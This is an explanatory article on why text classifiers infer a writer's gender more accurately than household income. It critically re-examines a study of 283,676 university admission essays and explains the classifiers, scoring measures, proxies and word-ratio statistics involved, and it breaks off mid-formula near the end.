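# Why gender is easier to infer from text than household income

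## What does it mean to infer gender or income from a text?

Author profiling means guessing facts about a writer from what they wrote. The guess usually comes from a text classifier, a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "woman" or "man", or "household income above the median" or "below". The program bases its guess on the words in the text and on patterns in other people's writing.

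Such programs usually do better at inferring gender than household income. Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues (2019), in *AI and Holistic Review*, found this difference in 283,676 university admission essays and traced it to a handful of words used almost entirely by one gender. That explanation could be right but incomplete, because researchers also obtain their data on gender and income in very different ways.

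### From authorship to income

Author profiling grew out of authorship identification, which means working out who wrote a text. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes how the field widened to include age, gender, native language and personality. Researchers took up gender early. In *Refs on Gender variation in written text?*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, Argamon (2000) reported about 72% accuracy at telling men's texts from women's using only pronouns, prepositions and other words without content. He also asked for references on gender in writing, since most of the work he had found dealt with speech. Two years later, Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2002) reached about 80% in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*. Work on age followed, and from 2013 research teams predicted both traits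 in a series of public competitions, the PAN shared tasks. Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017) reviewed 91 studies in *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?*, of which 71 dealt with gender, 44 with age and 20 with race or ethnicity. Work on income came late. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Volkova and colleagues (2015) described *Studying User Income through Language, Behaviour and Affect in Social Media* as the first study to infer the income of social media users automatically. Researchers then began using large language models to infer many traits together. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on profiling people from transcribed speech, cites 2024 work in which such models inferred personal attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles, with eight attributes in the data. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) includes a single prompt for inferring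 location, gender, age, occupation, place of birth, marital status, income and education.

In the 2002 gender study, Koppel and colleagues deliberately left out topic words. They counted 405 function words (such as "the", "for" and "with") and short sequences of parts of speech in 566 British documents, half by women and half by men. Women wrote 56 of the 58 documents in which "the" was fairly rare and "herself" fairly common. So a classifier can infer gender even from writing that doesn't mention a sport or a hobby. Some of these differences may still come from subject matter. In fiction, women used "she" about twice as often as men did, which could reflect whom they wrote about more than their style.

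### A classifier at work on one essay

Here is a short invented essay. "My team won the softball final in May. My aunt missed it, because she was working late to pay the rent. I still play softball on Sundays."

A simple classifier ignores word order and uses only how often each word occurs, for example "softball" twice and "team", "aunt" and "rent" once each. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a chapter of a widely used textbook, calls this a bag of words. The counts are the classifier's features, the measured properties it bases its guess on.

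The next step is to multiply each word's count by that word's weight, add up the products, and add a constant. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain this standard method in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*. A positive weight counts as evidence for one class and a negative weight as evidence for the other. The weights in the table are made up, and any word not in the table has a weight of zero.

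| Word | Count | Weight for "woman" | Product | Weight for "above-median income" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| softball | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| team | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| aunt | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| rent | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| constant | | | −0.8 | | 0.2 |
| **Sum** | | | **2.0** | | **−0.4** |

The method converts each sum *z*, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The gender sum of 2.0 becomes 0.88, and the income sum of −0.4 becomes 0.40. With the cut-off at 0.5, the guesses are "woman" and "below-median income". Both guesses use the same word counts with different weights. The gender guess is firmer, because "softball" is almost enough to determine it, while one more word with an income weight of 0.5 would reverse the income guess.

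The weights come from training on texts whose writers' gender or income is on record. A learning procedure adjusts the weights until the guesses fit those records as well as possible. Naive Bayes, an older and simpler method, instead calculates the weights directly from how often each word occurs in each group's writing.

A classifier with enough weights can fit chance patterns in its training texts, so a good fit to those texts is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. The researcher therefore sets some texts aside as test data and scores the classifier only on those. In cross-validation, the researcher splits the collection into, say, ten parts, trains the classifier on nine and tests it on the tenth, repeats this until each part has been used once for testing, and averages the results.

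Even a properly measured test score applies only to texts like those in the test. When Koppel and colleagues trained their gender classifier on fiction and tested it on non-fiction, or the reverse, it was right barely more than 50% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

### Scoring the guesses

Accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right. It means little without the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by always guessing the larger group. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a pie company that wants to find tweets about its pies. If 100 tweets in a million mention them, a program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them.

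The problem is worse when comparing two tasks with different baselines. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) cites a system that sorted blog writers into three age groups with 76.1% accuracy and guessed their gender with 80.5%. Accuracy was higher for gender, but the gain over the majority baseline was larger for age. The age baseline was 42.7%, so the classifier gained 33.4 percentage points. With two genders, the larger group makes up at least half of the writers, so the gain on gender was at most 30.5 points. Gender may still come out ahead if the measure is the share of the baseline's errors that the classifier removed, which was 58% for age and up to 61% for gender, depending on how evenly the two genders were split. There is no single correct adjustment. The same difficulty applies to the admission essays, where the baseline was 58% for gender and 50% for income.

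F1 is one of two other common scores. It combines precision (of the texts that the classifier labelled "woman", the share that women wrote) with recall (of the texts that women wrote, the share that it labelled "woman"). If these are *P* and *R*, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), an average that stays close to the lower of the two. The pie program has a recall of zero, so its F1 is also zero, which makes the failure visible. Cesare and colleagues recommend reporting such measures beside accuracy wherever the groups are unequal in size. But a program can get a high F1 without learning anything. If women wrote 60% of a set of essays and a program always answers "woman", its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.75. Averaging the F1 of both classes lowers the score to about 0.38, so it is worth checking which version a paper reports.

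AUC ("area under the curve") avoids the problem by measuring how well the classifier ranks texts. It is the share of all possible pairs of one essay by a woman and one by a man in which the woman's essay got the higher score for "woman". With two women and two men there are four pairs, and if the classifier ranks three of them correctly, the AUC is 0.75. Albert Einstein College of Medicine explains AUC the same way, using heart patients instead of writers, with 1.0 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 no better than chance. Because each pair has one member from each group, AUC doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so an AUC for gender can be compared with an AUC for income without adjusting for baselines.

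### A category and a sum of money

None of these scores can correct for a wrong label. If an applicant entered the wrong family income, a classifier that predicts the true figure is still marked wrong.

Datasets usually record gender as a category that the writer picked from a short list. The admission form in the study by Alvero and colleagues offered "Male" and "Female", and the researchers left out essays by students who gave no answer. Liu, Singh and Mneimneh (2021), in *A Comparative Analysis of Classic and Deep Learning Models*, also used two classes, because their data on Twitter users had only two. Two categories are a crude record of gender, but they suit a classifier because the answer concerns only the writer, the writer knows it, and for most people it stays the same from year to year. Some datasets also exclude unclear cases. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal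 of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, kept only Twitter users whose gender annotators could judge from names and photographs, which may well have removed some of the people who are hardest to classify.

Household income combines the earnings and other income of everyone in the household, so it can change when a parent loses a job or a grandparent moves in. A seventeen-year-old may never have seen a tax return and may not know the total. Students also report a single figure on the form, while their personal essays can draw on a whole childhood. Alvero and colleagues call reported income "not an objective measure", since some students entered 0 and others seem to have answered in thousands of dollars.

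Studies also define "income" differently. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues matched 5,191 Twitter users to job titles and, instead of asking what they earned, assigned each user the average yearly pay for that group of occupations in Britain. This was £10,793 for hairdressers and related jobs and £50,952 for production managers and directors. Every hairdresser in the data therefore has the same income, and a spouse's salary is not included. A classifier could predict this measure well by identifying a user's job and still predict household income poorly. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* instead prompts a language model to choose an income band from a list that begins with "No income" and "Low (<30k USD)".

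The number of groups researchers divide a trait into also matters. In the review by Cesare and colleagues, studies that sorted people into two age groups averaged an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for three groups and 0.71 for four. Scores varied this much with the choice of groups even though age has natural units and people know their own age. Income, which researchers often split at the median, is at least as sensitive to this choice.

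### Protected attributes, proxies and leakage

People worry about these guesses mainly because programs that read text can also help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a university place. Elazar and Goldberg use "protected attribute" for a factor, such as gender or race, that should play no part in a decision. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, uses "sensitive attribute" in much the same sense. Since the terms overlap, it helps to reserve "protected" for traits that a law or rule bars from a decision, as US employment law does with sex, and to use "sensitive" for the wider set of traits that people have reason to keep private or out of a decision. Family income is sensitive in this sense whether or not any law protects it.

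Deleting an attribute from the data often fails as a safeguard because other features can act as proxies for it. A proxy is a feature that stands in for an attribute because the two occur together, as a postal code can stand in for race in a segregated city. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) considers a job applicant's university major as a possible proxy for gender. Tschantz treats being a proxy as a matter of degree, so the better a feature predicts the attribute, the more of a proxy it is. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, start from the stricter idea that a perfect proxy and the attribute must each predict the other. The word "softball" would fail that test because, although an essay containing it probably comes from a woman, many women write essays without it.

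Leakage means that someone can recover the attribute from a text, or from a model's internal representation of the text, though nobody supplied it. Elazar and Goldberg tested for leakage from a model's representation. They trained a neural network to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, a task with no obvious link to gender. They then trained a second classifier to guess gender using only the lists of numbers into which the network had converted the tweets. It was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so gender had leaked.

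Leakage shows that the information is present, but proxy use also requires the model's output to change because of the proxy. Datta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank that decides on home loans by postal code, in a town with two mostly white areas and two mostly black ones. If the bank lends only in the two white areas, it uses postal code as a proxy for race. If it lends in one white area and one black area, perhaps because both are suburbs, anyone could still infer an applicant's likely race from the postal code, but the bank's rule doesn't use that information.

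The natural way to test whether a word affects an essay's mark is to replace the word and score the essay again. Suppose an automated scorer gives the softball essay a lower mark than the same essay with "tennis" in its place. The word "softball" then influences the mark, and it is also associated with gender. Whether this is proxy discrimination is contested. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* sets out a definition by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, which depends on why the word was useful to the model. They count it as proxy discrimination if "softball" helps to predict the mark only because gender is tied to the mark. If the word is useful for some other reason and is only incidentally associated with gender, they treat any harm to women as a more general kind of indirect discrimination.

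## What did the study of admission essays find?

Alvero and colleagues studied what a computer can infer about university applicants from their admission essays alone. If a simple program can infer gender or family income, a human reader may be reacting to the same clues without noticing. Selective universities in the United States practise "holistic review", in which staff read each applicant's personal essays alongside grades and test scores. In 2014 a group called Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, claiming that its version of this process was biased. Harvard won in 2019, but the judge suggested using statistics to check whether readers had biases they were unaware of. The team presented its study at a conference a few months later, in February 2020.

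### The essays and their writers

The 283,676 essays came from 93,136 applicants to a large public university system not named in the paper. All the applicants described themselves as Latinx, meaning of Latin American origin or descent. Alvero told Monterey County Now, in *Applied Intelligence*, that he emailed a couple of admissions officers, heard back from one, and requested every essay by a Latinx applicant, partly because he is Cuban American. One advantage of this restriction, noted in the paper, is that differences between ethnic groups can't account for the results.

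The applicants came from two admission cycles with different rules. In 2015–16, everyone answered the same two prompts and had 1,000 words to divide between them. In 2016–17, applicants chose four prompts out of eight and had up to 350 words for each. The average essay shrank from 480 words to 312. Because each applicant in the second cycle wrote four essays, about 69% of the collection comes from that cycle.

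The team discarded essays of fewer than 100 characters and all applicants who reported a household income below $10,000. Some of those low figures were probably mistakes, but the team also excluded these applicants because the classifiers did better without them. That second reason is a little uncomfortable, since some of the families may have been very poor, and dropping cases that are hard to classify raises a classifier's score. The effect may have been small. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, applied the same cut to 59,723 applicants to the University of California and lost only 1,911, about 3%.

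The researchers then divided the remaining applicants at the median income, which was $42,000 in the first cycle, $44,000 in the second and $43,000 for both cycles combined. They counted anyone exactly at the median as below it. Dividing at the median puts families only a thousand dollars apart into opposite classes, so the task is harder than it would be with a wide gap between the groups.

### Three classifiers

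The team compared three models, each more flexible but harder to interpret than the last. The first was naive Bayes. The second was logistic regression, the method in the softball example, using counts of single words. It had outperformed several other methods of moderate complexity that the team tried. The third was a small neural network with one intermediate layer of 150 units, which lets a model learn combinations, for instance that "eagle" should count for more when "scout" is also in the essay.

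Each model had to infer gender and income in each cycle separately and in both together, with five-fold cross-validation every time. These are the scores, in per cent:

| Classifier | Gender, 2015–16 | Gender, 2016–17 | Gender, combined | Income, 2015–16 | Income, 2016–17 | Income, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 73.3 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Logistic regression | 79.4 | 75.1 | 77.2 | 67.9 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
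| Neural network | 79.9 | 75.3 | 77.5 | 68.9 | 65.4 | 66.7 |

All three models predicted gender better than household income in both cycles, and they did better on the first cycle than on the second. The paper suggests that the shorter essays and the choice of prompts made the second set noisier, and that the 2016 presidential election may have affected what people wrote about. Adding the second cycle's essays more than tripled the total, but scores on the combined set were still lower than on the first cycle alone.

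On the combined data, the neural network beat logistic regression by only 0.3 points on gender and 0.2 on income. Alvero and colleagues conclude that the problem is "fairly linear", meaning that adding up the evidence from separate words captures nearly everything this network could find. This fits an explanation based on vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence about language in general, because a network with one small layer is a poor test of what sentence structure or tone might reveal. The researchers also say they might have achieved higher accuracy if that had been their only aim.

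In a later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), Alvero, Dong and colleagues used University of California essays to predict scores on the SAT, a standardised admission test. A simple linear model based on the essays' topics explained 48.6% of the variation in scores. The best of the more flexible methods explained 49.5%, with a slightly larger typical error, and several newer methods did far worse. Because the experiment predicted test scores, it can't show whether the same holds for gender or income, but it does make it seem less likely that the small gain in the earlier study was due to one network's design.

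### The words behind the guesses

The great convenience of naive Bayes is that anyone can look up what it learned about each word. For this purpose Alvero and colleagues used the frequency ratio, which is how many times as frequent a word is in one group's writing as in the other's:

FR(*w*) = P(*w* | group 0) / P(*w* | group 1)

Here P(*w* | group 0) is the probability that a word picked at random from group 0's essays is *w*. To take invented numbers, if "softball" made up 83 of every million words by women and 2 of every million by men, its frequency ratio would be 41.5. The paper lists the ten words with the highest ratios for each group, calculated from both cycles together:

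| Men | Women | Below-median income | Above-median income |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseball 14.8 | softball 41.5 | undocumented 6.5 | eagle 7.0 |
| skateboarding 14.5 | latina 39.3 | deported 6.3 | scouting 7.0 |
| gaming 12.4 | cheerleading 12.2 | rent 5.6 | switzerland 6.9 |
| scouting 12.0 | ballet 11.9 | ets 5.4 | jewish 6.8 |
| eagle 11.9 | girl 10.6 | upward 4.6 | paulo 6.7 |
| chess 9.7 | makeup 9.7 | bills 3.7 | irish 6.4 |
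| legos 9.3 | girls 8.6 | eld 3.6 | rowing 6.0 |
| lego 8.8 | female 8.5 | wage 3.6 | scout 6.0 |
| hardware 8.1 | daughter 7.9 | gangs 3.4 | brazilian 5.9 |
| rubik 7.0 | cheerleader 7.5 | nephews 3.3 | chile 5.9 |

"Ets" stands for Educational Talent Search, a federal programme that helps low-income students get to college, and "eld" stands for English Language Development. "Paulo" presumably comes from São Paulo.

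The paper says the income lists differ in narrative, with immigration and money worries on one side and scouting and foreign travel on the other. It says the gender lists differ in activities. That fits the men's list, but half of the women's words ("latina", "girl", "girls", "female" and "daughter") explicitly identify the writer, or someone she is writing about, as female. The men's list has no comparable words. When the interviewer from Monterey County Now remarked that boys were not bringing up their gender, Alvero agreed and asked whether admissions officers knew this.

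Alvero and colleagues argue that gender was easier to infer because the ratios for single words reach about 40 for gender but only about 7 for income. They add that "softball" and "Latina" imply "explicit gender segregation, exclusion, and identity", while for the income words these are only implicit. For example, no rule keeps poorer students from rowing or visiting Switzerland. This is their interpretation of the lists, and they do not test it, for instance by deleting the strongest words and rerunning the classifiers.

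The gender words are stronger markers than the income words. Even the weakest of the twenty gender words, "rubik", has a ratio of 7.0, the same as the strongest income word. The lists also overlap. "Scouting" and "eagle" (Eagle Scout is the highest rank in American scouting) are markers of both men and above-median income, so a classifier for either attribute could use them. But a frequency ratio doesn't show how many applicants used a word, and a strong clue that appears in very few essays can't improve a classifier's accuracy much.

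### Checking the comparison

The paper's second argument that gender is easier to infer is that the gender scores are further above the majority baseline. The paper puts that baseline at 58% for gender and 50% for income, and the neural network beat it by 19.5 points on gender and 16.7 points on income.

The 58% doesn't match the paper's own count of applicants, which has 56,435 women and 36,158 men. Women were therefore 60.9% of the 92,593 who reported a gender. Counting essays instead of people gives 61.1%. Removing very short essays should not have changed the figure much, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With 60.9% as the baseline, the combined results look like this:

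| Classifier | Gain on gender (points) | Gain on income (points) | Baseline errors removed, gender | Baseline errors removed, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.0 | 13.2 | 26% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 16.2 | 16.5 | 42% | 33% |
| Neural network | 16.5 | 16.7 | 42% | 33% |

Measured in percentage points, the gain is no longer larger for gender. The two better models improved on the baseline by almost the same amount for both attributes, with income very slightly ahead. They still removed a larger share of the baseline's errors for gender, because always guessing "woman" was wrong only 39.1% of the time. A 16.5-point gain removes about 42% of those errors.

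Unlike the other models, naive Bayes showed no advantage for gender. It gained more points on income, and the share of errors it removed was no higher for gender. This is a problem for the paper's explanation, because the frequency ratios come from naive Bayes. If a few very strong words were enough to make gender easier to infer, this model should show the advantage too. One possible reason it doesn't is that naive Bayes treats every word as independent evidence. It counts "softball" and "team" as two separate clues even when they come from the same story, which can push its guesses to the wrong side of the cut-off. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together, and switching to it added 6.3 points on gender and 3.2 on income. The advantage for gender may therefore depend less on the most extreme words than on how well a model weighs many words against each other.

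AUC would settle the comparison without a choice between points gained and errors removed, because it does not depend on the group sizes or the cut-off. Testing on equal numbers of essays by women and men would also work, because both baselines would be 50%. The paper reports neither, and calculating them now may be difficult. The original University of California essays that Alvero and colleagues re-analysed in the 2025 paper no longer exist, because the team's agreement to use them expired.

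It is also unclear whether the scores are accuracies or F1 scores. The results table in the 2020 paper by Alvero and colleagues labels them "accuracy", but the methods section describes them as average F1 scores. They are probably either plain accuracies or F1 scores averaged over both classes, since the paper compares them with baseline accuracies of 58% and 50%. Those two measures would usually be close together here. If the scores were instead F1 scores for a single class, a program that always answered "above the median" would get 66.7% on income, the same as the neural network.

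The paper also gives two different figures for its best result on income. The introduction has 79% for gender and 74% for income, and the conclusion has 80% and 69%. The results table supports the conclusion's figures, with highest scores of 79.9% for gender and 68.9% for income, both from the neural network on the first cycle. Alvero seems to have used the higher income figure when telling Monterey County Now that the program was right about income "70-something percent of the time".

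### One group, one kind of writing

Several of the strongest words are specific to this set of applicants. "Latina" is the clearest case. "Undocumented", "deported" and "eld" would probably rank lower among applicants whose families had been in the country for generations. But the link between essays and income also holds in a broader group than Latinx applicants. In the 2021 study, Alvero and colleagues used a random sample of all first-year applicants to the University of California, and essay topics explained 16% of the variation in household income.

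Admission essays are also unusually personal. The 2020 paper omits its prompts to protect the university's identity, but the appendix to *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists the University of California's, which cover the applicant's greatest talent or skill, most significant challenge, and efforts to overcome an educational barrier. Prompts like these give applicants reason to write about softball or paying the rent, and laboratory reports by the same students would contain far fewer such words. The essays also predate chatbots, which may have changed how applicants write. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) links greater use of language models in admission essays to admission penalties that differ between socioeconomic groups.

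Finally, the scores are for single essays, although an admissions officer reads everything an applicant sends. If an applicant mentions softball in only one of four essays, the classifier lacks that clue when it scores the other three. Combining the essays should help, and in the 2021 study all four essays together did predict income somewhat better than single essays. No one has reported whether combining them would help more with gender or with income.

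A related problem could have made the 2020 scores too high. The paper doesn't say whether all the essays by one applicant stayed in the same fold during cross-validation. If they didn't, a classifier could have been trained on a girl's essay about her ballet school and then tested on another of her essays about the same school.

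## How much can one word reveal?

Alvero and colleagues attribute the better guesses about gender to individual words that are stronger evidence. They argue that a word with a high frequency ratio makes the guess about an essay more certain, and that more certain guesses make the classifier more accurate across the whole collection. The first claim follows from arithmetic, but the second holds only if enough essays contain the word.

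### From a ratio to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of one group divided by the probability of the other:

odds after the word = odds before the word × frequency ratio

If women and men wrote equal numbers of essays, the odds that a woman wrote any given essay would start at 1 to 1. The word "softball" multiplies those odds by 41.5, which gives a probability of 41.5/42.5, or about 98%. A guess based on "softball" alone would therefore be wrong about one time in 42. The strongest income words, including "eagle", have a ratio of 7.0. The same calculation gives 7/8, or about 88%, so a guess based on "eagle" alone would be wrong one time in eight.

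The starting odds also affect the probability. About 61% of the applicants who gave a gender were women, so the odds that a writer is a woman start at 1.56 to 1, and "softball" raises the probability to 98.5%. "Baseball" favours men by a ratio of 14.8, which would give a 94% probability that the writer is a man if the starting odds were even, but gives only 90% here.

### Adding up the words

Naive Bayes repeats this multiplication for every word in the essay. In practice, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, programs add logarithms instead, because adding is faster and a product of hundreds of small probabilities can become too small for a computer to store. With two groups, the calculation is

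log(odds) = log(starting odds) + the sum of log FR(*w*) over all the words in the essay

The natural logarithm of 41.5 is 3.73. "Baseball" favours men, so it contributes −2.69 to the score for "woman". If the writer is initially equally likely to be a man or a woman, an essay that mentions each sport once scores 1.03, which means odds of 2.8 to 1, or a probability of 74%, that the writer is a woman. Most words have ratios close to 1 and logarithms close to zero, but an essay has hundreds of them and their small contributions can add up.

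The addition is correct only if the words are independent within each group, and "eagle" and "scouting" aren't, since both come up in essays about becoming an Eagle Scout. Each has an income ratio of 7.0, so naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 49 and gives 98%. If the two words always appeared together, the second would add no information, and the correct figure would still be 88%. A single scouting story can therefore count for more in the income guess than one mention of softball does in the gender guess.

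Repetition causes the same problem. If an essay uses "softball" three times, each use multiplies the odds by 41.5, for a total factor of more than 71,000, although the second and third uses add almost no new information. Jurafsky and Martin describe a variant, binary naive Bayes, that counts each word at most once per document and often does better on tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable. It corrects for repeated words but not for related pairs like "eagle" and "scouting".

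### How often the clue is there

The ratio of 41.5 helps only when an essay mentions softball, and most essays by women presumably don't. A word's usefulness therefore also depends on its coverage, the share of texts in which it occurs.

Suppose a program can check for only one word, and the two groups are the same size. If the word is there, the program guesses the group that uses it more. Otherwise, it guesses the other group. Its accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the word's coverage in the two groups. If coverage is *p* in the group that uses the word more and *r* times lower in the other, that difference is *p*(1 − 1/*r*), which is 0.86*p* for a ratio of 7 and 0.98*p* for a ratio of 41.5. At equal coverage, "softball", with its ratio of 41.5, would improve on a coin toss by only 14% more than a word with a ratio of 7. Even a word that only women used would add just half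 its coverage among women, so a word in 2% of women's essays adds at most one percentage point.

*Coming apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2020), a study of how well survey answers identify a person's income group, gender and other memberships, uses an example to show how badly ratios can mislead. In one pair of groups, 0% and 5% of people give a certain answer. In another pair, 10% and 20% do. The ratio is infinite in the first pair and 2 in the second, but the best guess of a person's group from that answer is right 52.5% of the time in the first pair and 55% in the second.

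The rule extends from one word to whole essays. For each possible essay *x*, the best guess is whichever group is more likely to write it. If the groups are equal in size, the share of correct guesses is half the sum, over all possible essays, of the larger of the two probabilities. This can be rewritten as

best accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × TV(A, B)

TV(A, B) = 1/2 × Σ |P(*x* | A) − P(*x* | B)|

TV is the total variation distance between the groups. It is 0 if both write the same essays equally often, and 1 if no essay could have come from both. Bertrand and Kamenica use this identity to interpret their accuracies as distances. If the neural network's 66.7% on income is a plain accuracy, the distance between the two income groups' essays is at least 0.33. The gender score can't be converted this way because the identity requires groups of equal size.

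### A worked comparison

Accuracy is a crude measure of how much a single word reveals, because a correct guess counts the same whether it is made with 55% or 98% certainty. That difference can decide the outcome when a classifier combines many clues. Mutual information accounts for it by measuring how much, on average, checking for the word reduces uncertainty about the group.

The unit is the bit. If one group has probability *p*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

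H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit when both groups are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. Mutual information is the entropy before checking whether the text contains the word minus the average entropy afterwards.

Alvero and colleagues don't report what share of essays contain each word, so the percentages here are invented. Suppose each comparison is between two groups of equal size. A gender word appears in 2% of women's essays and 0.048% of men's, a ratio of about 41.5. An income word appears in 8% of essays by writers with household incomes below the median and 1.43% of essays by those above it, a ratio of 5.6, the same as for "rent" in the real data.

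The gender word appears in about 1% of essays, where it reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.16. In the other 99%, its absence lowers the probability of "woman" only from 50% to 49.5%, so the uncertainty hardly changes. Averaged over all essays, the reduction is about 0.009 bits. The income word leaves more uncertainty when it appears, 0.61 bits, but it appears in nearly five times as many essays, so its average reduction is larger, about 0.019 bits.

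| Invented example | Gender word | Income word |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in the group that uses it more | 2% | 8% |
| Coverage in the other group | 0.048% | 1.43% |
| Ratio | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Probability of the group when the word appears | 98% | 85% |
| Share of all essays with the word | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Mutual information | 0.009 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Accuracy from this word alone | 51.0% | 53.3% |

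The weaker word carries about twice as much information. A higher ratio helps when coverage is equal. With 2% coverage, a ratio of 7 would carry about 0.005 bits and a ratio of 41.5 about 0.009. But a fourfold difference in coverage can easily outweigh that advantage.

The example also shows that a single word reveals little. If words occurred independently of each other, a classifier would need at least six words like the invented income word, or at least eighteen like the gender word, to reach 66.7% accuracy on groups of equal size.

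So the top of a ratio list can't by itself explain why one attribute is easier to infer. Real gender words might have high coverage as well as high ratios, in which case Alvero and colleagues would be right, but the published list isn't enough to tell. Researchers could find out by converting each word's ratio and coverage into information and adding it up over the whole vocabulary, once for gender and once for income. The sum would be approximate, because words like "eagle" and "scouting" share much of their information, but it would still show whether the gender total comes mostly from twenty striking words or from thousands of ordinary ones.

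Ordinary words are worth examining. The British study by Koppel and colleagues inferred gender with about 80% accuracy without using any topic words. Taddy (2010), in *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis*, gives a theoretical reason to include ordinary words. If each group draws its words at random from its own fixed distribution, one weighted sum of word frequencies across the entire vocabulary retains everything the text reveals about the group. Each word contributes its weight multiplied by its frequency, so a common word with a small weight can matter more than a rare word with a large one.

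### Counting words or counting writers

A few enthusiasts can also inflate a ratio in the essay study, because it counts every use of a word.

Another invented case has 10,000 essays by women and 10,000 by men, all the same length. Five men mention softball once each. If 200 women also mention it once each, the ratio of women's uses to men's is 200 to 5, or 40. If instead 20 women write whole essays about softball and use the word ten times each, that ratio is still 40. But only 20 women and 5 men have used the word, so the ratio of essays containing it is 4. The share of women who use it falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the word's contribution to accuracy falls from about one percentage point to less than a tenth of a point.

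Repetition could affect a word like "softball", since someone who writes about her team will probably name the sport several times. "Latina" or "daughter" may appear only once even when it matters a lot to the story. Counting each word once per essay, as binary naive Bayes does, removes the problem within essays. But the applicants wrote two or four essays each, so counting each word once per applicant would be better still.

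### Unstable ratios

A ratio is also unreliable when either count is small. In the invented case, the ratio of 40 depends on five mentions by men. It would have been 67 with three mentions and 25 with eight. The real collection has more than 170,000 essays by women, so women may have mentioned "softball" often enough to give a reliable count. The paper doesn't report the men's count, which may be too small.

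If the count is zero, the ratio is infinite. In naive Bayes, a single use of the word would then rule out a group regardless of everything else in the essay. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count. Jurafsky and Martin describe the simplest version, which adds one.

Smoothing prevents infinite ratios but doesn't make a ranking trustworthy. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared Democrats' and Republicans' words in US Senate speeches about abortion in 1999 and 2000. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times a Democrat's, which makes sense. For "April" they were 7.4 times as high, which looks like an accident of scheduling. Adding 0.5 to each count still left obscure words at the top. Monroe and colleagues say a minimum frequency doesn't solve the problem either, because the ranking then tends to favour words that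 barely pass it.

Ranking words by the difference in their frequencies, instead of the ratio, had the opposite problem of favoring very common words. The Democratic list began with "to" and the Republican list with "the", because small random variations in such words produce large differences. Accuracy depends on differences in coverage, but the raw differences are noisy too.

Monroe and colleagues recommend log-odds with a prior. The prior works like a quantity of imaginary text added to each group's speeches, with the same mixture of words for both. For groups A and B, the difference in a word's log-odds is

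δ = log[(*y*A + α) / (*n*A + α₀ − *y*A − α)] − log[(*y*B + α) / (*n*B + α₀ − *y*B − α)]

Here *y* is the number of times a group used the word, *n* is the group's total number of words, α is the number of imaginary uses of the word, and α₀ is the total amount of imaginary text. Dividing δ by its standard error, which is roughly the square root of 1/(*y*A + α) + 1/(*y*B + α), gives a *z*-score. The *z*-score is high only if the difference is large compared with the variation that chance would produce.

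For example, suppose two groups have each written a million words, and let α be 0.5. One group uses a rare word 4 times and the other never does. The smoothed ratio is 9, but the *z*-score is only 1.5, below the conventional cut-off of 1.96. A second word occurs 560 times in one group's writing and 100 times in the other's. Its ratio is lower, at 5.6, but its *z*-score is about 16.

In their preferred version, Monroe and colleagues took the imaginary text's word frequencies from Senate speeches on all topics, so common words needed stronger evidence to stand out. On the Republican list, words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced "the", "of" and "be".

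This would make the essay lists more reliable, but it wouldn't explain the accuracy gap. A *z*-score grows with the amount of text, so even a tiny difference can pass the cut-off in a collection this large. Monroe and colleagues wanted to describe what the parties disagreed about, and they object to using classifiers for that purpose because everyone already knows each senator's party. A list can describe those disagreements very well without showing how much each word improves a guess.

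### What one phrase gives away

In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) developed a measure that combines ratios with frequencies across a whole vocabulary. They used it to test whether Democrats and Republicans in Congress differ more from each other in their speech than they used to. Their data covered speeches from 1873 to 2016, with 7,732 speakers and about 508,000 distinct two-word phrases.

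They imagine a listener who knows how often each party uses every phrase, starts with even odds, and hears a politician say one phrase. The measure is the probability that the listener can then expect to assign to the speaker's true party:

π = 1/2 × Σ *q*A(*j*) ρ(*j*) + 1/2 × Σ *q*B(*j*) [1 − ρ(*j*)]

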